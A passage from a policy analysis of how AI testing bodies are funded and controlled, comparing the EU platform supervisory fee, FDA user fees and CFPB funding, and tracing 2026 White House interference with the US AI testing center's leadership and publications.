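Here $C$ is the Commission's estimated cost, $U_i$ is a coefficient that rises with the number of monthly users in the EU, and $T_i$ reflects how much of the year the service was supervised. If two services were supervised all year, the one with twice as many users pays about twice as much.

No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year (European Commission, 2023). A provider with a profit of €2 billion pays at most €1 million, and one that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission charges the shortfall to other providers that are below their caps.

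The fee raised €54.8 million in 2025 to cover costs in 2026, and every provider paid by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). EU budget rules reserve the money for these supervisory tasks. In 2025 the fee paid for the equivalent of 138 full-time staff, almost twice the 71 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units in July 2026.

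The fee didn't make hiring fast. The Commission recruited 80 people for its Digital Services Act work in 2025, but later than planned. Partly because of the delay, it spent €42.6 million on the tasks covered by the fee, 27% less than the expected €58.2 million. It must take the surplus into account when it estimates costs for 2027. Even with this reserved income, the Commission still relied mainly on contract staff. Only about 34 of the 138 full-time equivalents were officials or temporary agents.

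The companies have also challenged the fee in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had distrusted the companies' user counts and used estimates based on data from two outside firms. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method for all companies, but ruled that it had to set out the method in a delegated act rather than attach it to each decision. A delegated act is a type of EU rule to which national governments and the European Parliament can object before it takes effect.

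The companies still had to pay for 2023. The judges found no error in that obligation and kept the annulled decisions in effect while the Commission fixed the method. The Commission has up to 12 months from the date the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, so the 12 months had not started then, although some reports gave the deadline as September 2026. Eleven cases over fees from three different years were pending that March. The companies also object to the use of group-wide profits to calculate the cap, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

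### Would a similar fee work for the AI Act?

The AI Act as adopted contains no supervisory fee. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 included only a narrower charge, which companies would pay for the assessment of certain high-risk AI systems before sale. That charge would cover individual checks, not the continuous supervision of general-purpose models, so a fee like the one platforms pay would need another change to the law.

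The amount needed would be small. In 2025 a contract agent cost the Commission about €127,000 on average, including overheads. The 160-person team that eight think tanks requested would therefore cost about €20 million a year:

$$160 \times 0.127 \approx 20.3$$

The 0.05% cap would be a bigger problem. To raise €20.3 million under it, the Commission would need to charge companies with a combined annual net income of at least €40.6 billion. Google's parent company alone earns more than that, but a specialist AI developer that loses money would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. Most of the fee would probably fall on a few large technology companies whose profits come from other businesses. A fee based on revenue, or on the computing power used to train a model, would match the work of supervision more closely.

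### Drug fees that Congress must still approve

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, plus yearly fees for drugs already on sale. Together the fees cover most of the cost of the reviews. Fee income is far more stable than a loan or a gift, but the agency remains under Congress's control.

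Congress has to renew the law behind the fees every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027. The FDA can collect and spend only as much in fees as an appropriations act allows. When government funding lapsed in October 2025, the agency could keep reviewing drugs with fees left over from earlier years, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. The law also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of ordinary appropriations on drug reviews, which makes it harder for Congress to replace public money with industry money.

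Drug companies pay fees because they can't sell a new drug without approval. AI companies can release a model in the US without having the center test it, and the bills to write the center into law would keep testing voluntary. If the center charged for voluntary tests, some companies would probably submit fewer models. Congress could avoid this by charging every large developer, whether or not it submitted models for testing.

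### Permanent funding at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders and other financial companies, has the strongest kind of funding a body can have without earning its own income. Congress created it in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without an annual appropriation. The bureau's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount.

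Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's requirement for an appropriation. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two. The majority held that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. Congress doesn't have to renew the law every year. Congress could therefore give an AI testing body permanent funding too.

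The ruling didn't protect the bureau from a director who wanted less money. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave a legal argument for stopping the money altogether. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the office interpreted to mean profits. The Federal Reserve had been operating at a loss, so under this interpretation there was no money for the bureau to draw on.

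Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that theory on 30 December, calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau of funding (Fortune, 2025). Vought then asked for $145 million for one quarter (PYMNTS, *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*). In March 2026 a California judge permanently barred the bureau from relying on the theory (law firm Goodwin, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*, 2026). In September an Oregon judge ruled for a coalition of 22 state attorneys general and held that Vought's successor, Mark Paoletta, must request the necessary funding (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026).

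Permanent funding spared the bureau a yearly vote, but Congress could still cut the money, and it did so more successfully than Vought. In July 2025 Congress lowered the bureau's cap from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. This reduced the limit by 43%, from $785.4 million in 2024 to $445 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding*. Congress made the cut through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas abolishing the bureau would probably have taken 60 votes.

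The courts kept money available to the bureau but did not restore its work. Its staff fell by 679, almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026). After announcing new priorities, the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped or withdrew from 57% of its enforcement cases. It started one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. Its leaders also planned to cut the workforce by 67%, but in July 2026 a judge approved an agreement with the staff union to pause layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026).

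The bureau's funding rules gave its supporters specific requirements to enforce, and they won in three courts. The US center has less protection because no law requires anyone to request money for it. But the bureau's rules were written on the assumption that its director would want it to function. The EU's platform fee has a similar weakness, since the Commission estimates its own costs and could choose to supervise less and charge less.

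### The risk of depending on the companies

The usual objection to fees and gifts is that a tester will be lenient with the companies that pay it. The problem is most serious when payment is voluntary, because a company that dislikes a report can stop paying, and a tester that expects this may soften the report without being asked.

One answer is to pool the payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit private AI auditors, fund them with industry fees and assign them to companies. Because companies wouldn't choose their auditors, an auditor would gain little by pleasing one. But the fees would be opt-in, and only a few companies develop the most advanced models. If five of them contributed equally and one left, the scheme would lose a fifth of its fee income.

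A compulsory formula removes that threat. Meta and TikTok have sued over the EU fee every year since 2023, but they still paid the latest one on time, and they can't reduce it by objecting to an investigation. They can make the Commission spend time defending its method, but that is a much smaller burden than losing the income.

Compulsory fees work less well when companies can choose their supervisor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks paid fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision, and a bank could join or leave the office's supervision by changing its legal form. Washington Mutual alone supplied up to 15% of the office's revenue. Senate investigators later found that the office had repeatedly deferred to Washington Mutual's managers before the bank failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years after the failure. An AI fee would need to cover every large developer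 in a market without letting any of them choose its regulator.

Congress can also set the rates in law, so that the agency doesn't have to negotiate its income with each company. But drug companies still have influence over how the FDA works, even though none of them can refuse to pay, because the agency negotiates review deadlines and other goals with the industry before each five-year renewal of the fees. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines attached to the fees caused the harm without any company buying an approval.

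Ordinary budgets don't exclude industry influence either, since AI companies can lobby appropriators. A compulsory, pooled fee at a rate set in permanent law would probably leave a tester less exposed to any one company than gifts or opt-in payments would. The US center would need Congress to create such a fee and let it keep the proceeds. The voluntary agreements under which it now tests American models give it no power to make anyone pay.

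## Whether money or appointments steer the work

Fees, loans and appropriations all affect how many tests a body can run. It is harder to establish whether they also affect which tests it runs, because the people who grant the money often choose the managers too. The Trump administration's 2027 budget request for the US center listed purposes for the new money.

### The aims in the 2027 request

NIST told Congress that the increase would promote American AI, its adoption abroad and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The work would include analyzing leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

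(The $11 million for tests is new money, separate from the center's existing base, which happens to be the same amount. The House Science Committee ran the two together in its July briefing.)

The agenda behind this budget request predates it. The phrase about free speech and American values comes from a heading in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. Under that heading, the center's task was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. The $5 million was therefore probably meant for tests of Chinese models, although the wording could also cover political bias in American ones.

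The center had also started this work before the administration asked for more money. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" among its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The slides gave the center five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST was paying for all of this from its existing base funding. The increase would have let the center do more work in a direction the White House had already chosen.

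The stated aims wouldn't bind NIST much either. If Congress simply added the money to NIST's lump-sum appropriation, the agency could legally spend it on other AI tests.

### Control through the budget office

In *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* (2016), Georgetown University law professor Eloise Pasachoff argued that scholars had underrated the White House budget office. They had mostly studied its review of new regulations. Pasachoff studied the staff who examine agencies' budgets and found that these staff influence policy at nearly every stage.

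US agencies send draft budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget in early autumn. Its examiners question the agencies about each program, and around late November the office returns its decisions, a step called passback. These decisions can cover policy and wording as well as funding amounts. An agency can appeal, but after the president publishes the budget, its officials have to defend it before Congress, even if they originally wanted something different. The same examiners later help apportion the money.

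Pasachoff was concerned that most of this happens in private. Outsiders see the final request but not the agency's draft, so they can't tell who wanted what. The published document would look the same whether NIST's staff planned the tests themselves and borrowed the Action Plan's language because they expected the examiners to like it, or the budget office added the $5 million item against the staff's wishes.

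The same submission contains a plainer example of budgetary control. NIST told Congress it would follow new government-wide grant guidance that bars using federal money to publish research results unless a statute requires publication or an agency has approved it in advance. NIST presented this as a way to save money, but it would also let officials decide which grant-funded findings the government pays to publish. The rule doesn't explain why the center's own reports stopped, though, because NIST can put those on its website without paying a journal.

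### Control through spending restrictions

Congress can steer an agency by forbidding it to spend money on particular activities. These bans are called limitation riders. In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), the political scientist Jason MacDonald found that Congress passes hundreds of them in a typical year, and more when it disagrees with the president. Riders are convenient because a president will rarely veto a whole spending bill over one clause. They usually lapse with the bill, but Congress can renew them every year.

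The best-known rider on research dates from 1996, when Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The rider didn't prohibit research on gun injuries, but Congress also redirected the $2.6 million the agency had been spending on that research, and the agency largely avoided the subject for two decades. Congress clarified in 2018 that such research was allowed, and provided $25 million for it in fiscal 2020. By controlling a small sum, Congress changed what government scientists studied, with little effect on the agency's total budget.

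The executive branch doesn't always comply with spending restrictions. In 2011 Congress used the spending bill that also funds NIST to bar NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China. The science office met Chinese officials anyway, relying on the Justice Department's view that the ban unconstitutionally limited the president's power over diplomacy. GAO found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings.

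Congress has so far set a maximum budget for the US center and left the choice of tests to others. It could also attach a rider to NIST's funding, for example one that forbids officials to spend the money on blocking the release of the center's unclassified findings. That would protect publication fairly strongly, but riders work better for stopping something than for getting it done well, and no spending ban could make a director choose useful tests.

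### A new mission for the same money

The center's history is evidence against the idea that its budget steers its work. Its funding ceiling was $10 million both before and after Lutnick changed its name and tasks in 2025, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for that year. Lutnick didn't have to ask Congress for a vote or move any money to redirect the center.

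It is less clear how much the center's daily work changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described the renaming as more than cosmetic, with the emphasis moving from safety to standards and innovation. NIST's March slides omit the word "safety" from the focus areas. Yet the center was still testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and studying how outsiders can hijack AI agents, a subject it had published on in January 2025, before the renaming. The evaluations of Chinese models were the main visible addition.

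A steady funding ceiling also doesn't guarantee steady spending. NIST, for example, had uncommitted AI money from 2025. When a budget is small, each change of priority displaces more of the existing work. With roughly 24 people, the center can't easily add a series of tests on Chinese models without dropping or delaying something else. The budget may not have set the center's new direction, but its small size probably made the old work harder to keep.

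### Britain's change of remit

British ministers changed their institute's purpose just as easily. Its 2023 launch paper had listed biased outputs among the things it should test. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Fourteen months after that announcement, the American administration asked Congress to pay for work on free speech.

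Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said that the institute's work wouldn't change. He was at least partly right. Later that year, Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from the institute, published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of how chatbots change political opinions, with almost 77,000 participants. Political persuasion falls well outside a narrow definition of security.

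The institute had no multi-year settlement when its name and remit changed in February 2025, so the change doesn't show that such a settlement failed to protect its purpose. Its £240 million came four months later and funded operations under the security remit from the start. The change may even have helped the institute get the money, since a security body is easier to defend to the Treasury, but that is speculation.

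The settlement lets the institute plan how many researchers to employ until 2030, but ministers could still give those researchers different subjects next month without reopening the budget. Ministers can also add subjects by funding new bodies, as the October 2026 package did with the AI Biosecurity Lab and National Agentic Security Unit. British ministers therefore do steer AI research with money, even if they didn't need it to change the institute's remit.

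### The US center in 2026

The American changes of 2026 happened faster, and on a budget that Congress had settled in January.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The administration asks Congress for $27 million for the center |
| April | Collin Burns loses the director's job within days; Commerce picks Chris Fall |
| May | Commerce deletes web text on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
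| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House has reined in the center |
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let the center publish |
| 20 July | Commerce confirms that Fall has resigned |
| Late July | The center and the British institute publish a joint assessment of a Chinese model |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna sends Lutnick questions about the center |
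| 8 November | The Associated Press reports the informal link to a White House office |

Three accounts of Burns's removal differ, but none gives money as a reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House stepped in four days after Burns had started, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic.

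The reasons for Fall's departure are even less clear. Khanna (2026) wrote in one part of his letter that Fall had resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head.

The halt in publication came with a larger change in who tests AI models. The June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with AI companies and researchers. Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal story named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its reports.

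Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. That argument is harder to apply to propaganda. Khanna cited reports that the center had omitted information on content manipulation from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the Action Plan had specifically recommended studying it.

The halt was partial. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website in July, after the reported order. Officials may have allowed an exception because Kimi K3 comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, or because the assessment was a joint project with an ally. The UK AI Security Institute separately published cyber results for two other models that summer.

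The order contradicted the administration's own April budget request, which had asked for money to publish evaluations. By early June, White House officials had told the center to stop publishing. Congress hadn't yet granted the new money, so officials weren't defying an appropriation. But including publication in the budget request evidently didn't protect the center from an order that required no funding.

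### What Congress asked and what it heard

Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote seven weeks before Khanna, although ABC News dated Congress's questions about the missing reports to August. In his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to let the center keep working alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research.

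Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to give specific justifications for the deleted web page, the blocked reports and the removal of both directors, and to say whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September, but Commerce doesn't appear to have published any.

Kratsios testified before the House Science Committee on 22 July, two days after Fall's resignation became public. FedScoop reported that he told Obernolte the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. Kratsios, one of the officials Budd had asked about publication, was thus supporting a larger budget while the restriction was in place.

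The administration has been similarly reluctant to explain its testing policy to outsiders. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework. In September, the administration had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In November, the White House also didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

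Letters from individual members of Congress can embarrass an agency, but they can't compel it to publish. The appropriators, who write the spending bills, could make some of NIST's money depend on an answer, a power Khanna's select committee lacks.

### How far the dates settle the cause

In 2026, the center's director changed twice and most of its publishing stopped, while its allowance was the same in September as in January. A budget cut therefore can't have caused these changes.

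The dates don't rule out less visible budget pressure. NIST needed the White House's support for its 2027 request, and in late March it was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its 2026 spending plan. Managers in that position may accept an instruction they would otherwise resist. But nobody has reported such a bargain, and civil servants usually follow White House instructions anyway.

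The dates also don't show that appointments caused the halt. Fall was the administration's own choice and was still director when the order came. If Cairncross gave the order, it came from outside both the center and the Commerce Department, and a different director might have received the same one. Fall resigned about six weeks after the press reported the halt, perhaps because he objected to it or perhaps by coincidence. The rival view of budgets usually emphasizes law and appointments, but here the power to give the director orders seems to have mattered more than who the director was.

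NIST expected the center to publish four reports on advanced models in fiscal 2027 even without a budget increase, which allows a partial test of whether money steers the work. If the center keeps its $11 million and publishes none by the end of September, lack of money will be a poor explanation. If Congress attaches a rider requiring publication and the reports resume, that would be good evidence that Congress can use its control of money to restore the center's purpose as well as to fund it.

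### Would closeness to the White House bring money?

Some hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the center more money, but critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. ABC News based its report of the new arrangement on two anonymous former officials and didn't name the White House office involved.

That office probably can't pay for the center itself. The White House science office, for example, requested only $7.965 million and 33 staff for fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee. That amount is less than the center's existing base funding. The office would have to help through the president's budget. The timing is good because the budget office usually makes its passback decisions around late November, and a supporter inside the White House could argue for a larger request for 2028.

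But the administration had already asked for $27 million for the center in April, months before anyone reported the new arrangement, so the center didn't need to be this close to the White House to get a generous request. Getting Congress to agree is harder. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and they may not want to give more money to a testing body that answers informally to Trump's advisers unless they can also decide what it publishes.
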